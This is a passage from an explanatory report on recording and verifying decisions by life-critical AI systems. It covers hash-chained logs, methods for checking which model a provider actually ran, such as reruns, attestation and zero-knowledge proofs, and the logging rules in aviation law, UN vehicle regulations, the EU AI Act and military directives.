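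These methods take little time, storage or money. Bindschaedler and colleagues' system took about 48 millionths of a second and 512 bytes per entry. They published one hash per 100 entries on a blockchain, a public ledger copied across many computers. They estimate that 100,000 entries would cost $2.30 on a cheap network built on Ethereum, compared with $6,885 on Ethereum itself. At one entry per second, the operator would have up to 100 seconds to rewrite an entry before the hash covering it became public.

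### Missing entries and false readings

If an action never reaches the recorder, it gets no hash or sequence number, so its absence leaves no gap in the chain. Bindschaedler and colleagues say that their system can't show that the log is complete.

Designers can sometimes make missing entries visible in other ways. A system that should issue an advisory every second leaves a gap in the timestamps if it skips one. A hospital agent acts at irregular times, so a gap wouldn't reveal a missing entry, but the pharmacy's software could reject any order that doesn't include the hash of a stored entry. Investigators could also compare the log with the number of doses the pharmacy dispensed.

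A hash chain also doesn't show whether an entry is true. On the Lion Air flight, it would have protected the false angle-of-attack reading and the correct one equally, and investigators would still have needed the second sensor's reading to see that something was wrong. An attacker who takes over the recorder can also write false entries with valid hashes and signatures.

### Checking which model ran

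An unaltered record can still name the wrong model. In *NanoZK*, Wang (2026) lists ways a provider could save money at its customers' expense, such as running a cheaper model, compressing the weights without saying so, or returning stored answers.

A provider can commit to a model's weights by publishing their hash before anyone uses the model. After an accident, investigators can check that the weights they receive match the hash. A match shows that they have the file the provider committed to, but not that this file produced the output.

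A checker can test a record by running the model again. *Deterministic, Reproducible Inference in Exact Integer Arithmetic* (2026) replaces rounded numbers with integers so that a repeat run gives an identical output, which the checker can confirm by comparing hashes. A match proves more when the record contains more of the output. ACAS Xu has only five advisories, so a different network would often give the same one. If all five scores match to the last bit, a different network is very unlikely to have produced them.

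### Rerunning with a tolerance

Rerunning a model on different hardware may give a different answer because of rounding, so a mismatch doesn't prove that the provider cheated. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) tests whether the difference is too large for rounding to explain.

Language models commonly pick each token by adding random noise to every candidate token's score and taking the highest total. A checker with the same weights and random seed can reproduce the noise and recompute the totals. Suppose the checker computes totals of 2.4 for "have" and 2.3 for "know", but the provider's answer contains "know". The gap is 0.1, which rounding might explain. If the answer instead contains a word with a total of 0.4, the gap is 2.0, which is much more suspicious. The checker averages the gaps over many tokens and compares that average with the average from honest runs.

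With 300 tokens, the method separated honest runs almost perfectly from runs in which the provider had compressed the weights from 16 bits to 4. A subtler change, storing some intermediate values in 8 bits, typically took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens to detect. When the honest runs came from several types of GPU, the basic version of the method couldn't reliably detect a small increase in one model's randomness setting. It could reliably detect the increase when the checker used the same hardware as the provider.

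This works well for auditing a provider but less well for investigating a single answer that led to a death. When the set-up deviated only slightly from the correct one, more than 95 per cent of the tokens often still matched, so a short answer may contain no evidence of the deviation. Karvonen and colleagues therefore also tested a version in which the provider stores a compressed summary of the network's intermediate values. This version detected 4-bit weights from two tokens. But a provider could invent an answer, run the right model over it and store a perfect summary, so the summary doesn't show that the model generated the answer. The researchers recommend combining the two methods when the stakes are high.

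Both methods require the weights, so customers can't use them to check a model whose developer keeps the weights secret. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) proposes that these customers repeat parts of the computation inside protected hardware. Tolerances are also hard to set. *CertClaim* (2026) reports that existing audits either falsely accuse providers who have made authorised changes or miss models derived from the one the provider claims to run.

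### Attestation and mathematical proof

In hardware attestation, a protected part of the processor signs a statement containing a hash of the software it has loaded. If the statement also covers the weights, an investigator can compare it with the provider's published commitment. The method is fast, but *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) points out that users have to trust the manufacturer and the design of the protected part. Attestation could also help with missing entries by showing that the software that passes an agent's actions to the recorder is unmodified.

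A zero-knowledge proof relies on mathematics instead of the manufacturer. The provider turns the network's calculations into equations, commits to all the values in them, and proves that the equations hold without revealing the weights. The verifier can check many equations at once by combining them at random. Suppose the provider claims that 3 × 4 = 12 and 5 × 6 = 31. With random multipliers of 4 and 9, the combined error is

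4 × (12 − 3 × 4) + 9 × (31 − 5 × 6) = 9

Since the result isn't zero, at least one claim is false. Several errors could cancel out, but this is extremely unlikely when the multipliers come from a very large range and the provider can't predict them.

Such proofs now take much less computing power. The table compares zkLLM, an influential system from 2024, with results from *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026) and Solberg (2026), in *Sable*. The zkLLM figures are those reported by Xia and colleagues.

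| Source | Model | Tokens | Time to prove | Per token | Hardware |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | 13 billion weights | 2,048 | 803 seconds | 0.39 seconds | One GPU |
| *Bits Under ZK-LLM* | GPT-2 Large | 16 | 526 seconds | 33 seconds | Processor with 32 threads |
| Solberg | 32 billion weights | 4,096 | 92.5 seconds | 0.02 seconds | One newer GPU |

The results aren't directly comparable, because the hardware and security levels differ. Solberg's proof costs 6.4 cents at public GPU prices and takes 41 to 50 times as long as running the model.

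Solberg's proof has two limitations that matter for investigators. It covers an integer version of the model, whose most probable token matches the ordinary version's at only 86.3 per cent of positions, so the provider has to use the integer version for its real answers. The proof also isn't zero-knowledge, and Solberg calculates that about 20,000 proofs would reveal a secret model's weights. The system is meant for models whose weights are already public.

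Solberg also describes FlashProve, a system from Anthropic that does hide the weights and works on a model with 400 billion of them. It proves about 111 tokens per second on one GPU. By default, each proof covers a window of 1,024 tokens but checks only the token that follows, so each checked token takes about nine seconds of GPU time. FlashProve doesn't check random choices, and an answer that the provider has cut short still passes.

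Checking only part of the calculation takes less computation. In *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026), the provider commits to the value of every node. The customer then picks a random path from the output back to the input, and the provider reveals the values needed to check each node on it. In the two-node network described earlier, an input of 3 gives hidden values of 3 and 0 and an output of 3. If the provider claims an output of 5, the check at the output fails, because 3 − 0 = 3. If the provider also changes the first hidden value to 5, the output passes its check, but the check at that hidden node fails.

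This takes the provider milliseconds instead of minutes. But a single check can miss cheating, because a path through the second hidden node would not include the false value in the first. The method is best at detecting a model that behaves very differently from the promised one. It also reveals some of the network's values.

For ACAS Xu, an exact rerun is simpler than any of these proofs, because the network is small and an accident investigator can have the weights. Zero-knowledge proofs are worth the extra work mainly when the person checking isn't allowed to see the model.

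### Who should keep the record

In the Tesla case, the company being sued held the main copy of the evidence. An outside witness with a hash of the file could have proved that the file existed but couldn't have recovered it from the hash. Somebody other than the operator therefore needs a full copy after a serious accident.

For routine decisions, the operator can keep the full records and an outsider can keep the hashes. Bindschaedler and colleagues say that a hash chain on storage that can't be overwritten is enough for internal audits. If two organisations have agreed on an auditor, they can use a shared public log or a timestamping service. A public blockchain is most useful when they haven't agreed on anyone to trust.

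When several companies run parts of a system, they may not want to share their logs. Ojewale and colleagues suggest that each company publish signed references to its log entries, with hashes and a few non-sensitive details such as the model version. An auditor can then check that the logs are consistent with each other without reading all of them.

### Deleting data without breaking the chain

Privacy law may require an operator to delete a patient's data, but removing an entry breaks the chain. Bindschaedler and colleagues avoid this by putting only hashes and basic details, such as the time, in the chain. They encrypt the full entries and store them separately. The operator can then delete a full entry without breaking the chain, but nobody can replay that decision afterwards.

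Encryption also lets the operator disclose three entries out of a thousand by handing over three keys. But in this system, the keys for a group of entries come from one group key, so the operator can recalculate an entry's key after destroying it, and the entry isn't erased. The operator can also recalculate a destroyed group key, because the group keys come from a master secret. Giving each entry an independent random key would take more storage but let the operator erase one patient's data without affecting anyone else's.

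The operator should mix a separate secret value into each entry before hashing it, and delete that value with the entry, so that nobody can guess the data from the remaining hash. Bindschaedler and colleagues caution that destroying keys may not satisfy the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, depending partly on the jurisdiction and on whether the remaining details can be linked to a person.

Every deletion should create a log entry that records who deleted what, when and under which rule. The operator also needs a way to suspend deletion as soon as it learns of an accident. If Tesla had had both, its copy of the crash data might have survived, or the log could at least have shown who deleted it.

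## What laws and standards require to be recorded

Good records help a company that operates a life-critical system find faults, but they can also show a court that the company was to blame. Regulators have therefore made some records compulsory. Their rules are most specific for airliners, where they list each measurement that must be recorded, and least specific for autonomous weapons.

### Flight recorders

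US rules require airliners built since August 2002 to record 88 kinds of data, including altitude, airspeed, the pilots' control movements and whether the autopilot is on. For the collision-avoidance system TCAS, the recorder must store enough data every second to show whether the system was issuing an instruction to climb or descend. The list doesn't include tau, the estimated time until the two aircraft are closest, or the other values TCAS calculated to produce that instruction. Investigators can often recalculate these values from the paths of the two aircraft because people wrote TCAS's logic.

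The flight data recorder must hold the last 25 hours of data. The cockpit voice recorder on most US airliners holds only the last two hours of sound. In January 2024, one recorded over the sound from an Alaska Airlines flight that had lost a panel from its fuselage in mid-air, because nobody stopped the recorder in time. Congress passed a law that year requiring 25 hours of sound. European rules have required the same for new large airliners since 2021. After an accident, the airline must keep the recordings for at least 60 days, or longer if investigators ask.

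In the United States, the NTSB takes charge of the recorders and reads them. The law bars the agency from publishing cockpit audio, but it can publish a transcript of the relevant parts.

### Event logs for automated driving

UN Regulation 157, in force since 2021, applies to systems that keep a car in its lane and control its speed while the driver does something else. The car must log when the system switches on or off, alerts the driver to take over, starts an emergency manoeuvre, detects a collision or fails severely. Each entry gives the event, the reason where one applies, the date and the time to within a second. An investigator must also be able to tell which software version was running.

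If a driver claims after a fatal crash that the system was in control, the log can show that it switched off four seconds before the crash because the driver took the wheel. The regulation doesn't require labels, predicted paths or images, so the log can't show what the system had detected. If investigators of the Tempe crash had had only these entries, they would not have found the rule that discarded the woman's earlier positions.

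The regulation sets no fixed retention period. When the memory is full, the system overwrites the oldest entries first. A footnote equates 2,500 entries with six months of use, or about 14 a day, so a car that logged 50 a day would fill the same memory in 50 days. National law determines who may read the entries. In Germany, for example, the owner of a car involved in an accident must release them to people who need them for a legal claim, and the limit on keeping them rises from six months to three years.

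A newer regulation goes further but is not yet in force. The UN's vehicle forum adopted it on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). The United Nations (2026) notified member countries of the draft on 30 July and gave them six months to object. If no more than a fifth object, it will take effect as Regulation 185 no earlier than the end of January 2027. UN News (2026) had expected it to take effect about a month after adoption.

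The new regulation covers fully driverless cars, buses and lorries. It relies less on fixed tests than on a safety case, in which the manufacturer argues from evidence that the vehicle is safe enough. It also requires a data storage system. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) reports that in April 2026 the group drafting the recording rules proposed requiring images from seven seconds before a triggering event to seven seconds after it. That would have covered the whole sequence in Tempe, where the system first detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact. The transport consultancy TRL adds in *Regulatory preparation for ADS approval* that data storage systems log when the car brakes, signals or falls back to a safe stop, so that investigators can check whether it followed the right procedure.

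Like any log that depends on triggers, this one can miss failures that the system doesn't detect. Fire may also destroy the memory. Aviation standards require a flight recorder to survive an hour at 1,100 °C, but the group drafting the vehicle rules still disagreed about fire-resistant storage in February, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Event Data Recorders/Data Storage Systems for Automated Driving* (2026). The United States, where Waymo runs its taxis, is not a party to the agreement under which Regulations 157 and 185 were issued.

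### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act applies to many industries, so its logging rules are much more general. They cover two groups of "high-risk" systems. Annex III lists systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as software that decides which emergency patients doctors see first. Annex I covers AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices.

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed most of these rules because the technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. The postponed rules now apply from 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 for Annex I systems. In the table, the provider is the company that develops or sells the system, and the deployer is the organisation that uses it.

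| Article | Duty | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | The system must be able to log events automatically | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
| 19 | The provider keeps the logs it controls for at least six months | Same |
| 21 | The provider gives an authority access to those logs on a reasoned request | Same |
| 26 | The deployer monitors the system and keeps the logs it controls for at least six months | Same |
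| 86 | The deployer explains certain decisions to the people affected | 2 August 2026 |

Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires logs that help people recognise risks and substantial changes to the system, follow its performance after sale, and monitor it in use, but it doesn't list the fields to record. The provider of a hospital's AI system could argue that a log of warnings, staff overrides and software updates serves all three purposes. Nobody could replay a decision from that log, because it wouldn't contain the patient's data.

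The article specifies log fields only for remote biometric identification, which recognises people at a distance, for example by comparing faces in a street with photographs of suspects. These logs must include at least the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match, and the people who checked the result. They don't have to include inputs that led to no match, so an investigator could examine a false match but might have no image to examine if the system missed someone.

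The EU AI Act requires providers to keep logs for a period that suits the system's purpose, with a minimum of six months, and *Record keeping*, a compliance guide, describes the same rule for deployers. A family that learned of a fatal error after seven months might find that the hospital had lawfully deleted the log. If the log still existed, Article 21 would give an authority, but not the family, a right of access to the provider's copy.

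Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives people a right to an explanation of decisions based on most Annex III systems, if those decisions have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful. The deployer has to explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. For example, a hospital could say that the software ranked a patient as non-urgent and that a nurse followed the ranking. The article doesn't require the hospital to show which part of the input caused the ranking.

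Mahale points out that this right has applied since August 2026, although the logs that could support an explanation won't be compulsory until 16 months later. A deployer might argue that the right has no effect yet, because Article 86 applies only to high-risk systems and the 2026 amendment also postponed the section that determines which systems are high-risk.

### Systems outside the Act's logging rules

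Many life-critical systems won't have to follow Article 12 even in 2028. The 2026 amendment confirms that only a few articles of the Act apply directly to aircraft and motor vehicles. The Commission must take the Act's high-risk requirements into account when it writes new rules for those industries. The amendment moved machinery into the same group, but machinery law must reflect the Act's requirements, including those on recording and keeping logs, by 2 August 2028.

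The Act also defines an AI system as one that infers from its input how to produce outputs, and its introduction excludes systems based only on rules that people wrote to carry out operations automatically. Article 12 would therefore not require logs from a machine with software like the Therac-25's, even though such a machine could kill patients. Medical device law would still apply. The distinction makes some sense because investigators can read hand-written code, but in Tyler they needed a log as well.

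Older designs can also be exempt. A provider that has lawfully sold even one unit before the rules apply can keep selling that design without meeting them, unless it changes the design significantly. The amendment's explanation of this exemption doesn't mention retraining, so it leaves open whether retraining a learned model counts as a significant change.

### Two draft logging standards

Engineers need more detail than Article 12 gives them, and two standards are meant to supply it. The international one is ISO/IEC 24970, *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging*. The European one, prEN 18229-1, refers to it and relates it to the Act. In June, *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) reported that ISO/IEC 24970 had reached its final draft, while prEN 18229-1 was still at the stage where national standards bodies comment. ISO/IEC 24970 was still a final draft in November. Once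 the EU officially cites a European standard, authorities presume that a provider who follows it meets the corresponding parts of the Act.

The 2025 draft, CEN-CENELEC's *prEN ISO/IEC 24970* (2025), groups the events that should trigger a log entry under three headings:

- Operation, such as software errors, unusual inputs, and users' requests and their outcomes.
- Automated monitoring, such as a suspected attack, an input outside the system's intended domain, or model drift, in which performance changes as conditions move away from those in the training data.
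- Human oversight, such as a person intervening.

According to VDE's *EU AI Act* (2025), a summary by the German engineering association, the draft requires log entries to include timestamps, the component involved, and details of any error and how the system handled it. It doesn't require a fixed format, but it sets rules for storing logs and sharing them with outsiders, who must have permission and be able to protect the data. VDE's summary doesn't list weights or random seeds, so a log that follows it may not be enough to rerun a neural network.

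prEN 18229-1 covers how providers choose events through risk management, what deployers need for monitoring, and what the instructions must explain about logging. This puts much of the responsibility on the provider's judgement before an accident. The drafters of ISO/IEC 24970 acknowledge the difficulty and write that developers "cannot fully know what is important to log until the system is running". That is a good reason to store complete inputs when they are small, as they are for ACAS Xu, instead of trying to predict which ones will matter.

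### Autonomous weapons

The AI Act excludes military systems. The January 2023 version of the US Defense Department's Directive 3000.09 covers weapons that can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. It applies whether the weapon uses hand-written algorithms or learned models.

For weapons that use AI, the directive requires auditable methods, data sources, design procedures and documentation, and it requires relevant personnel to have an adequate understanding of the technology. These duties concern how developers built the weapon. The directive doesn't specify what the weapon must record during an attack, how long anyone must keep the record, or who outside the department may read it. A department could document how its engineers chose the training images for a targeting network and still have no copy of the image the network received before the weapon hit the wrong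 building.

The directive requires developers to run regression tests after a software change to confirm that critical safety features still work. If machine learning changes how the weapon operates, the weapon must be tested again.

### Aviation rules for learned models

Flight recorders store what an aircraft did, but regulators also need evidence that a learned model was fit for use in flight. EASA, the EU's aviation safety agency, published specifications for trustworthy AI in NPA 2025-07, which is still a proposal. EASA wrote them in response to the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. Those requirements include the logging duties in Article 12, so the specifications are one way those duties could come to apply to aircraft. They would first cover the parts of aviation that the Act identifies and could later extend to others.

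Developers can't use DO-178C to trace requirements to a network's weights, so industry groups are writing a separate standard for machine learning. EUROCAE, which develops European aviation standards, will publish it as ED-324, and its American partner SAE as ARP6983. EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still listed ED-324 as a draft in late October 2026, with publication planned for 31 December. Supporting material will follow by mid-2027, including an analysis of what the standard lacks for reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward.

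The same page describes AI systems as having "fundamentally non-deterministic qualities", unlike other aircraft software. That is misleading for a model such as an ACAS Xu network, which designers can make exactly repeatable. A standard focused on randomness could leave out traceability, which is the harder problem.

In the United States, the FAA's June 2026 report, *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems*, concludes that assurance and certification methods need significant advances before AI/ML systems can be integrated safely. It recommends more research on monitoring models in flight and on how people work with them, but it doesn't require anyone to keep records.

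### What the rules leave out

The table compares the rules with the four questions that a decision record should answer.

| Rule | What happened? | Can an investigator replay it? | Why this output? | Was it right to act on it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flight recorders | Yes, in detail | Partly, from recorded flight data | Rarely | Partly: voices and warnings show what the crew knew |
| UN Regulation 157 | Main events only | No: software version but no sensor input | Only the reason for some events | Partly: shows whether the system was driving |
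| UN Regulation 185 (not in force) | Events, and images around a trigger | Not guaranteed: images may differ from the network's exact input | Partly | Partly: safety case |
| EU AI Act | Events relevant to risk and monitoring | Not expressly required | Explanation of some decisions | Partly: documentation of purpose and tests |
| ISO/IEC 24970 (draft) | Errors, requests and interventions | Not guaranteed | Mostly details of errors | Partly: inputs outside the intended domain |
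| Directive 3000.09 | No list of events to record | Not expressly required | Auditable design, but no record of each decision | Partly: tests and reviews before use |

The largest gap is in the replay column, because none of these rules expressly requires an operator to keep the exact input, the weights and the numerical settings together. Regulators developed flight recorders for aircraft with conventional controls and software, so the recorders would need additional fields to cover a learned model in the cockpit.

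Another gap is who controls the evidence. After a plane crash, public investigators take the recorder. Under the AI Act, the provider and deployer keep the logs, and Articles 12 and 19 don't require them to send hashes of the logs to an outside party. Regulation 157 requires protection against tampering, but it wouldn't have applied to the car in Key Largo, because Tesla's Autopilot only assisted the driver.
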